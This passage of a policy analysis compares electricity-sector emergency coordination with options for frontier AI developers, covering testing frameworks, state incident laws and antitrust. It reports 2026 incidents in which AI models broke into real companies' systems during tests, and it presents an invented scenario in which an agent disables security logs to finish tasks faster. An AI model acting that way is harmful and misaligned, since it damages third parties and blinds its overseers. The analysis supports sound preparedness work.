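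However, according to the same Congressional Research Service brief, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. The title of an October Lawfare article (Conner 2026) calls the new arrangement a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

Officials finished the testing framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They briefed the companies on August 4. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that invitations went to "senior representatives" of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, but it is unclear whether any chief executives attended.

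Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that day that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed the questions this left open, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments.

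The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. That reason does not apply to the rules for taking part. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join a system they had not seen. A newer developer might reach the frontier without knowing what the government expected of it or whom to contact.

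Even a company at the briefing could struggle to tell who is in charge. The order's section on testing gives roles to the Treasury, the NSA, the cyber agency CISA, the Commerce Department, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. In July, Whitford (2026) reported for the news service MLex that civilian and intelligence agencies did not appear to be coordinating their decisions about model releases. Utilities had the same problem in 2010, but they now deal mainly with the Department of Energy.

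Relations with the government have also been tense at times. A briefing from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) mentioned a court ruling against the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. A company fighting one agency in court can still cooperate with another, but its lawyers will probably be slower to approve a frank phone call with officials.

### Gold Eagle

The June order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle in mid-July, about two weeks late. The secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security praised it in the announcement, which described "a wartime footing" against cyber threats.

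AI models now find software flaws faster than people can sort through the reports, and Gold Eagle is meant to help. If several companies' models find the same flaw in software that controls water pumps, for example, Gold Eagle is supposed to merge the reports, confirm that the flaw is real and help get a fix to the plants that need it. It cannot order a software company to repair anything. At the launch, the administration had not announced which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Anthropic was expected to take part.

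Quartz (2026), relying on a CNBC story with one unnamed source, reported early on that Gold Eagle would decide which companies got access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CISA's August 14 fact sheet instead described a tool for collecting, checking and merging reports, which then go through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University. Faegre Drinker concluded that the administration had "substantially scaled back" the program.

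The security experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed a month after the launch had mixed views. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, thought a well-run clearinghouse would be valuable. But she noted that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports could sit for weeks or months. She also warned that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of an AI coding company, argued that the private sector was already doing the work well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had given this role. Several experts doubted that the Treasury had the right expertise or relationships.

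Funding is another problem because the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the next fiscal year.

Gold Eagle could prevent some emergencies by getting flaws fixed before attackers exploit them, but it is not meant to manage an emergency that has already begun. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised companies to keep reporting active attacks through their existing channels and to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covered everything they did with Gold Eagle.

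### The planned information-sharing center

The administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director to set up an AI version of the E-ISAC. AI companies would exchange warnings there and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals, banks and utilities. Existing centers each serve one industry, and this would be the first to cover a technology that all those industries use.

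Progress seems to have been slow. In an undated article, Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo on the center was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, said the administration wanted to design the center so well that industry would not feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". He spoke before the government replaced its framework for private meetings with industry in July 2026. The Nvidia group's plan for its own exchange came later, in August, so some companies had evidently decided not to wait for the center.

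The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative could fill part of the gap. Congress created it at CISA in 2021 to plan cyber operations and share threat information with companies. Just Security calls it essential, but it deals only with cyber threats, so it would not be the obvious place to discuss whether several developers should withdraw models that were helping people make a biological weapon.

### Reporting to the states

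State laws impose the only binding duties in the table. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting such incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

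These laws ensure that an official eventually learns of a serious incident, even if the company would rather keep it quiet. Their deadlines suit investigation and oversight better than a fast-moving emergency. Some utilities, by contrast, must report a serious cyber event within an hour. Other developers don't learn of a report made to a state unless someone passes it on.

Deciding what counts as a reportable incident can take longer than writing the report. A policy analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology compared the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks (Khan 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident that companies had to report was still unsettled. California's law has its own definitions, but a company in the middle of an incident may not yet know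 whether the incident meets them.

OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main requirements of the state laws nationally and then override those laws. Khan was concerned that if the override came before the federal system worked, developers could for a time have no binding duty to report.

### When models broke into other companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers faced a new kind of incident in which their models entered real companies' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

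The public learned of these break-ins one company at a time:

| When | What became public |
|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic began to disclose its incidents |
| By August 3 | OpenAI had disclosed a breach as well |
| August | Meta confirmed that its model had hacked another company, according to CNN |
| September | Google confirmed that Gemini had entered companies' systems, according to The Indian Express |
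| September 9 | Anthropic had disclosed four incidents |

UK government testers reported a further case involving Claude. This makes it more important to know whether the unpublished US framework discourages developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, developers could lose outside testers who have already caught a problem.

These are the dates of the companies' public disclosures. It is less clear when the companies told the system owners, federal officials or one another. Those private warnings matter more in an emergency, because a company whose network a model has entered needs to know quickly so it can look for damage. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, so anyone who had downloaded it also needed a warning.

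Other developers also urgently needed to know, because once one company had found that a test was connected to the internet by mistake, the rest could have checked their own tests the same day. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was a natural way to warn them, but it is unclear whether anyone used it. An early warning could not have prevented the other break-ins if they had already happened by July 30, but it might have helped the companies discover them sooner.

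The August 4 meeting at the White House was about the testing framework, which the June order had already required by August 1. The meeting came days after the first disclosures, and officials may well have discussed them, but it does not show that the government had a procedure for calling the developers together after an incident.

These cases were a mild test, as none seems to have caused a national emergency and the companies had time to investigate and publish their findings. They would have much less time if a stolen model were attacking hospitals, or if a model were still active in other companies' systems and nobody knew how to stop it.

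### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, adding it to the 16 existing sectors, such as energy and water. The group applied CISA's test for new sectors. A sector must have a common function, its disruption must be capable of causing severe national harm, existing rules must be inadequate, and the industry must be likely to benefit from closer coordination.

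The group's strongest argument is that a few companies build the models on which many other industries rely, so a flaw in one model could affect banks, hospitals and government offices at once. No company can defend against that alone. Designation would give the industry a lead federal agency and a formal way to coordinate with it. Companies in designated sectors can also get free cybersecurity services and threat intelligence.

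The proposed sector would include data centers, chip designers and chip factories as well as AI developers. That breadth makes sense for protecting the supply chain, but a chip factory and an AI developer would have little useful information to share with each other about a misbehaving model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to be the lead agency for AI. Jessica Maksimov, who coauthored the group's proposal, told CyberScoop that CISA already manages eight critical infrastructure sectors and is used to handling problems that affect more than one of them (*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

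Two former officials were less sure this would go smoothly. One of them, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicted a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy. He had seen a similar effort for space systems run into trouble because "everyone in the government has to agree" on the lead agency. He still expected frontier models to be covered eventually, perhaps as part of an existing sector such as information technology. Under ANCHOR-CI, the new framework for private meetings with industry, CISA can add individual companies to existing sectors and call urgent meetings.

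Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expected the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic eventually. He thought CISA was well placed to lead, but he warned against simply telling the new sector to work like the others, since the 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors were "all over the place".

His warning fits the history of the electricity industry, whose coordinating council existed before chief executives took it over. A designation could give AI developers a lead agency and a council but still leave the work to people who cannot make commitments for their companies.

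### Agreeing on responses in advance

Developers' published safety policies describe what each company will do before it releases a dangerous model, but they contain much less about how several companies and governments would respond together if those precautions failed. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, examined this gap in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). He argued that in a crisis, companies and governments would hold the important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others were reasoning.

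Mengesha explains the gap mainly in economic terms. Everyone benefits if companies prepare for a crisis, but the company that prepares bears the cost, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Vague plans also leave a company free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. The paper cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know how much was needed, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Developers face similar uncertainty, since they disagree about how close the danger is and do not know what the others would do.

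The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a set of crisis scenarios, which a public authority would keep. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans.

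Suppose a model has copied itself onto rented servers. The developer's plan might assume that the cloud company would shut the servers down within minutes, while the cloud company's plan might require a court order first. The registry would reveal that conflict in time to fix it before a real incident.

Under Mengesha's proposal, a company that files a good plan could earn lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the conditions it had set were met. These incentives would help discourage empty promises, but they would probably need new laws, and companies might still write plans too vague for them ever to lose the bond. The registry is untested, though the electricity council's Playbook and the GridEx exercises are a partial precedent for the underlying idea.

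### What the industries have asked for

In May 2026, trade associations asked the administration to work with AI developers and infrastructure operators on AI-related cyber risks. *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the signatories included software companies, community banks, health care leaders and electrical manufacturers. They wanted regular testing with frontier developers, trusted information sharing and agreed ways to respond to problems with advanced models. They also asked the government to simplify overlapping rules on reporting cyber incidents.

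The associations mostly wanted to update existing channels. They offered to join any process the administration convened, which left the government to decide who would meet and how often. The executive order came about two and a half weeks after Salivio's article and took up the idea of voluntary cooperation, though officials may well have been drafting it already.

A larger group published an open letter in August. Its 116 signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, according to International Business Times' *Big Tech Is Again Sounding the Alarm on AI* (2026). CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* says the letter called for more funding, tools, access to models and practical help for infrastructure operators that could not afford good defenses. Small utilities would be among those to benefit.

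The developers' proposals for federal law concentrate on testing. In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate models before release, without the power to block them. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse its release. The power to reverse a release could be very important in an emergency, but someone would still have to coordinate the shutdown with the hospitals and companies using the model.

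The forum of business leaders and officials proposed in a Just Security article would come closest to the ESCC. A business leader and a national security official would chair it together, and either could call an emergency session. It would cover many industries, with frontier AI as one of several concerns. It could also run joint exercises that build on GridEx, which the article cites as an example to extend to other sectors. The article does not mention the ESCC.

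## Could frontier AI developers copy the council?

Frontier AI developers could copy the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's contact lists, calls and exercises within a few months, with little more than one another's consent. Copying the way utilities help each other would be much harder. Utilities lend crews to companies they do not compete with, but an AI developer that withdraws a harmful model may lose customers to the rivals it is coordinating with. Developers that agree with each other to hold back models also risk antitrust lawsuits, and no one has clear authority over a developer that refuses to cooperate.

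| Feature | Electric utilities | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Mostly monopolies in separate regions | Direct competitors for the same customers worldwide |
| Who pays | Customers, through rates that regulators or local boards approve | Shareholders |
| Kind of help | Line crews who can work on most utilities' poles and wires | Staff who know mainly their own company's secret systems |
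| Visibility | Customers notice a blackout at once | Harm can look like ordinary errors for weeks |
| Speed | Days of warning before a hurricane, then days or weeks of repairs | Perhaps no warning, but a developer can quickly change a model on its own servers |
| Mandatory standards | National reliability and security standards | A few state laws on safety plans and incident reports |
| Government partner | The Department of Energy | Several agencies with overlapping roles |
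| Outsiders | Small utilities, which hear from the council through their associations | Startups, foreign developers and anyone running a downloaded model |

### Rivals who answer to shareholders

A utility with no local competitors risks little by lending 200 line workers. But if an AI developer turns off its most popular model for a week, customers can switch to another company's model the same afternoon, and some will not come back. The developer's shareholders bear that loss, and other developers could not sensibly reimburse them, because paying a competitor to stay off the market comes close to what antitrust law most clearly forbids.

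Some likely members have also faced each other in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI and Apple in August 2025, accusing them of working together to thwart competition, according to Fortune (2025). Executives may be reluctant to describe their company's weaknesses on a call with a company it is fighting in court.

Rivals can still cooperate against dangers that threaten all of them. Six large developers already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. A council could work the same way if it mostly shared warnings and rarely asked a developer to withdraw a product.

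### What one developer could lend another

A line worker from Ohio can start repairing poles in Florida on the first day, but an OpenAI engineer would be much less useful at Google because the companies' models, training code and internal tools differ. To help fix a fault in a model, the engineer might need access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so few companies would give a competitor access to them.

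Developers do have other things to lend. The most useful may be a test that reproduces a fault, since every other company can run it on its own models the same day. Security staff who trace hackers through office networks could also work at another company almost as easily as at their own.

If one developer has to turn off a model that hospitals use, another developer's model could take over some of the work, as long as the hospitals' software already supports both. This may be the closest equivalent to utilities lending each other line crews. Utilities can't replace each other's service in this way, because a house in Houston can't switch to another company's wires during a storm.

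An AI version of the utilities' Cyber Mutual Assistance agreement could let a developer that helps another check its own models for the same fault, but it would need to keep the information from staff who build competing products.

### Recognizing an emergency

The ESCC can manage without a published threshold for activating its emergency plan because everyone can see when a hurricane has hit. An AI council would probably need one, because the first company to notice a pattern of harm would have a commercial reason to dismiss it as a coincidence.

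Mengesha points out that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. Other fields have partly solved this problem in advance, with a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents and international health rules that set deadlines for countries to report certain threats. An AI council could start with a simpler rule, such as requiring a call whenever the same serious fault appears in two companies' models.

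Once developers recognize the problem, they may be able to act faster than utilities because they don't have to send crews to another state. Deciding what to do could then take longer than doing it, and waiting six hours for chief executives to assemble would slow the response. Each chief executive would need a deputy on duty around the clock with written authority to act. The chief executives could then concentrate on expensive decisions, such as withdrawing a flagship product.

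### Standards and a government partner

The ESCC is voluntary, but mandatory standards apply to its members whether or not they attend its meetings. Members of an AI council would be subject to far fewer such standards, so a developer could join every call and still have no tested emergency plan. The council could require members to have a plan, but expelling a company without one would exclude the member most likely to need help.

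Developers also lack a settled government partner, and relations with the government have sometimes been hostile. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) described the administration's standoff with Anthropic over access to its models, centered on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In September 2026, President Trump rejected AI leaders' calls for regulation, then announced an AI task force and an "AI czar" but gave few details.

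A company may hesitate to report a dangerous fault to an official who can cancel its contracts. The council would work better with one lead government office that had no say over purchasing, and developers could ask for such an office before asking for new laws. The arrangement would also need to last. Just Security notes that the government shut down several advisory bodies in early 2025, while the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative survived because Congress had written it into law.

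### Developers outside the room

The Frontier Model Forum includes no startups, and Musk's SpaceXAI has not joined, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A council could invite them. It would have more trouble with foreign companies and with open-weight models. Anyone can download, alter and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.

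Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities. If a council persuaded its members to withhold a dangerous ability, hackers might therefore get it for free from an open-weight model within about half a year.

That delay could still leave enough time to repair many of the flaws that hackers would exploit. Mengesha also argues that partial coordination helps the companies that take part, because they have a better idea of what to expect from one another. If an American company's widely used product is failing, its customers need help even if no Chinese developer joins the call.

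### Why it might work anyway

The small number of frontier AI developers is a big advantage. The ESCC has to reach more than 3,000 electricity providers, mostly through trade associations, while the chief executives of the leading US developers could all join one call. The developers also face many of the same dangers, and a serious accident at one could turn the public against all of them.

A council would also be cheap. The ESCC borrows a secretariat of about seven people from its associations. An AI council might need a similar number, plus a lawyer and someone on call at night. The companies could exchange contacts, agree on a severity scale and hold an exercise before Congress passed any legislation. Mengesha argues that it is better to set up an imperfect arrangement now than to wait for a perfect one, partly because institutions need practice.

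Chief executives could also get past obstacles that stop their staff. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. According to Just Security, legal review can be so slow that busy researchers don't ask for permission to contact a rival. A chief executive can have the lawyers approve a standard form of warning in advance, and can accept a small legal risk that a researcher could not.

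Chief executives can already phone one another, but an improvised call has no agreed limits on what they may discuss, and it may leave out a company whose leader is on bad terms with the others.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explains, courts treat the most blatant agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

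Warning a rival about a security fault is probably legal, and lending it an investigator may be too. Agreeing to hold back models is legally much riskier, because cartels also try to keep products off the market. Safety does not easily justify such an agreement, since courts applying the rule of reason look at effects on competition. According to Lawfare, one leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. That promise makes sense for a company afraid of falling behind, but if several developers made it, their promises could look very much like an agreement.

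Customers have already sued AI developers over coordination less formal than a council. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the four men's companies, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Amodei's essay had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. The lawsuit cites both statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

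The suit may fail, since publicly supporting an idea is not the same as making a deal. But developers' lawyers must now expect plaintiffs to ask for the notes from any joint call. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so a council could limit its calls to facts and let each company decide afterward what to do. A court might still infer an agreement if the companies all did the same thing.

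Congress could make this much safer. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced in July, would protect two things from antitrust law:

- **Sharing information and assistance:** The bill defines assistance to include staff, hardware and data, so it would cover most of what a mutual assistance agreement needs.
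- **Delaying or limiting AI models together:** Developers would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

The bill sets no waiting period after the notice, so developers could act within the hour. It applies to listed risks, including weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer monitor or control. In court, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The government could still get an injunction if their actions would probably increase the risks overall. According to Just Security, whose writers advised the bill's sponsors, these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely.

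The politics of an antitrust exemption are less promising. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, but it is unclear whether it will become law. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. The companies had asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called this request a ruse. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An emergency council, however, could work with a much narrower exemption than the one the companies requested.

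Many antitrust specialists would prefer guidance from the enforcement agencies to a formal exemption. Most of those the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. In late 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Guidance would help, but it could not stop customers or states from suing.

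Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The review often takes months, which is too slow for an emergency, but a council could submit its standing rules beforehand, including its limits on what members may discuss. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing options leave developers more room to coordinate than the antitrust debate suggests.

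*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can allow developers to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Courts generally expect a state to supervise the conduct it authorizes, so state officials might have to join emergency calls and approve the companies' decisions.

### Liability and secrecy

Even the Senate bill would leave developers open to other lawsuits. If a borrowed investigator accidentally deletes a hospital's records, the hospital could sue both the investigator's employer and the developer that asked for help. The two companies can agree in advance which of them pays, as utilities do for storm crews, but their contract would not bind the hospital.

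A developer that admits on a call that its model has hurt people creates evidence against itself. Just Security's proposal for a national security forum suggests an approach from aviation, where airline employees who voluntarily report safety problems get limited legal protection. The forum would protect a company's report but not the conduct it described, so victims could still sue over the harm. Without such legal protection, a developer might share the test that reveals a fault but say little about who was harmed.

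A council would also be a target for spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise this problem in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* for a proposed testing body that would have access to every leading developer's unreleased models. A council could avoid much of the risk by leaving models and detailed test results with the companies and keeping only contact lists, procedures and action items.

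### When a member causes the emergency

Hurricanes come from outside the electricity industry, but in an AI emergency, the developer that knows the most may also be the one whose model is causing the harm. That developer could be tempted to understate the problem, and its rivals to exaggerate it, because they stand to gain its customers.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, leaders in finance, energy and AI privately acknowledge that industry cannot provide its own neutral convener. An AI council should therefore have an independent chair, unlike the ESCC, whose co-chairs are utility executives. The developer at fault would supply the facts, and outside testers would check them. Customers and officials should also be able to request a call, so a developer could not keep an incident off the agenda by staying silent. These rules would help others learn the facts of an incident but would not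 force the developer to act on them.

### An illustration: the first 72 hours

The companies and events in this example are invented. The council has 15 seats:

| Seats | Number | Difference from the ESCC |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of leading US developers | 7 | No associations choose them |
| Smaller developers, in rotation | 2 | Seats rotate |
| Companies that host other developers' models | 2 | New type of member |
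| Hospitals, banks and utilities that use AI | 3 | The ESCC has no seats for customers |
| Independent chair | 1 | Utility executives lead the ESCC |

Any member or the lead federal agency can request a call. Deputies join within an hour and chief executives within six hours. An antitrust lawyer listens in and stops any discussion of prices, customers or future products. Under the assistance agreement, a developer that receives help pays the helper's costs and covers the helper's liability, except for gross negligence. Helpers may use what they learn to check their own models but not to improve their products.

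At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, an engineer at a hospital software company notices that an AI agent has been turning off security logs. Many companies use the agent, made by a developer called Alder, to maintain their servers. It has learned that it can finish tasks sooner without the logs, and it also leaves administrator accounts open. Criminals have used those accounts to lock the records of two hospitals.

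Alder's staff reproduce the fault in 30 of 100 test tasks, and at noon Alder requests a call. If Alder had delayed, the member representing hospitals could have requested one. The deputies join by 1 p.m., and Alder sends them its test. Birch, a rival, runs the test and finds the same fault in its own agent. Both companies had bought training tasks from the same supplier.

At 3 p.m., the chief executives and the lead agency join. Alder plans to turn off its agent, but the hospital member warns that this would stop overnight updates to pharmacy systems. Alder instead blocks the agent from changing security settings and requires a person to approve its other work at hospitals.

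Some hospitals want to switch to a third developer, Cedar, whose agent passed the test. When the executives start discussing which hospitals Cedar should take, the lawyer stops them because dividing customers among competitors could break antitrust law. The Senate bill's protection for sharing assistance would not cover that, so each hospital has to choose for itself.

**Wednesday.** Alder and Birch were about to release new versions of their agents. They want to agree to delay the releases until they have fixed the fault, but their lawyers tell them to decide separately. If the Senate bill were law, they could notify the Justice Department and make the agreement that morning. The bill's list of risks would probably cover the fault, because an agent that turns off logs is harder to monitor, but it probably would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad tax advice.

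Cedar lends Alder six investigators, who look for intruders on the hospitals' networks and never see Alder's model. A fourth developer, Dogwood, finds the fault in its own agent but refuses to restrict it. The lead agency can warn the public, but it has no general emergency power over AI like the Energy Secretary's power over the grid. According to Just Security, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days in 2026, but such controls would be an awkward way to deal with an agent already running in American hospitals.

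**Thursday.** A foreign developer has trained an open-weight model on the outputs of Alder's agent, and that model also turns off logs. Two hosting companies separately decide to stop offering it. Copies on private computers keep running, and a US order could not reach most of the copies abroad. The council sends the test and instructions for closing the open accounts to the E-ISAC and similar centers in other industries.

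By 9 a.m. on Friday, Alder has a corrected agent that shows the fault in only one of 1,000 test tasks. Alder offers it first to customers that have a person approve every change. Thousands of businesses still have to find and close the accounts that the old agent left open, which could take weeks.

| Step | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the test | Consent | Probably legal now, though a new law would reassure lawyers |
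| Restricting Alder's own agent | Consent | Alder makes this decision alone |
| Moving hospitals to Cedar | Consent | Each hospital chooses its own supplier |
| Alder and Birch jointly delaying releases | New legal protection | Competitors would be agreeing to keep products off the market |
| Lending investigators | Consent, preferably with new legal protection | A contract cannot stop a hospital from suing |
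| Telling the council who suffered harm | Consent, preferably with new legal protection | Plaintiffs could use the admission |
| Restricting Dogwood's agent | Power to compel | Dogwood has refused |
| Removing the open-weight model from hosting services | Consent | Each host must decide alone, because a joint refusal could look like a boycott |
| Stopping private copies | Power to compel | Even this would miss most copies abroad |

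The council helps most on the first afternoon, when Birch learns of a fault that it might otherwise have discovered through break-ins at its customers. This help requires only consent. The council does much less about Dogwood, and nothing in its procedures could change that.

### Staff-level coordination

In the example, the deputies found the fault in Birch's agent before any chief executive joined. Specialists understand a technical fault better than their chief executives do, and developers could bring them together by expanding the Frontier Model Forum and giving it an emergency phone line, standard warnings and members on duty at all hours. This would probably be the easiest option to set up.

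An arrangement among staff alone would work less well once a response became expensive. A security manager at Birch could confirm the fault but would probably need permission to delay a major release. AI developers could combine the two levels, as utilities do with the E-ISAC and the ESCC, by starting with the staff and adding a short list of executives to call when the staff cannot settle an issue.

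### A place in the information technology council

The information technology industry already has a sector coordinating council. Developers could join it without waiting for the president to make AI a separate sector, which could take a long time. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government declined to create a space sector in 2024, partly because space systems were already part of so many other sectors. Officials could say the same about AI. The group argues that AI is different because no existing regulator covers its main risks, and because it is unusually vulnerable to threats such as the theft of model weights.

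Joining the existing council would give developers a recognized channel to the government, including the urgent meetings that CISA can call under ANCHOR-CI, according to CyberScoop. But developers would share the council with many hardware and software companies that have other priorities, and its representatives might not be able to withdraw a product. A small subgroup of AI chief executives could solve both problems, but it would still need its own emergency procedures, and ANCHOR-CI would not protect its members from customers' lawsuits.

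### Compulsory powers

Only the government could have made Dogwood restrict its agent. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling in the United States. The White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan.

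Such a body would give AI the mandatory standards that electricity already has, and its staff would know the models before an emergency began. But testing before release would not have stopped an agent whose fault appeared only after customers started using it. The government would also need the power to order an emergency restriction. It could adapt the rules for grid security emergencies, which limit each order to 15 days unless the Energy Secretary renews it. Time limits and court review would be particularly important for AI, because a government could use an emergency order to punish a developer with which it had a dispute.

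Officials with this power would still need advice from the industry. An immediate order to turn off Alder's agent on Tuesday would have stopped the hospitals' pharmacy updates. An AI law could require officials to consult the council first if there is time, as the Energy Secretary must consult the ESCC.
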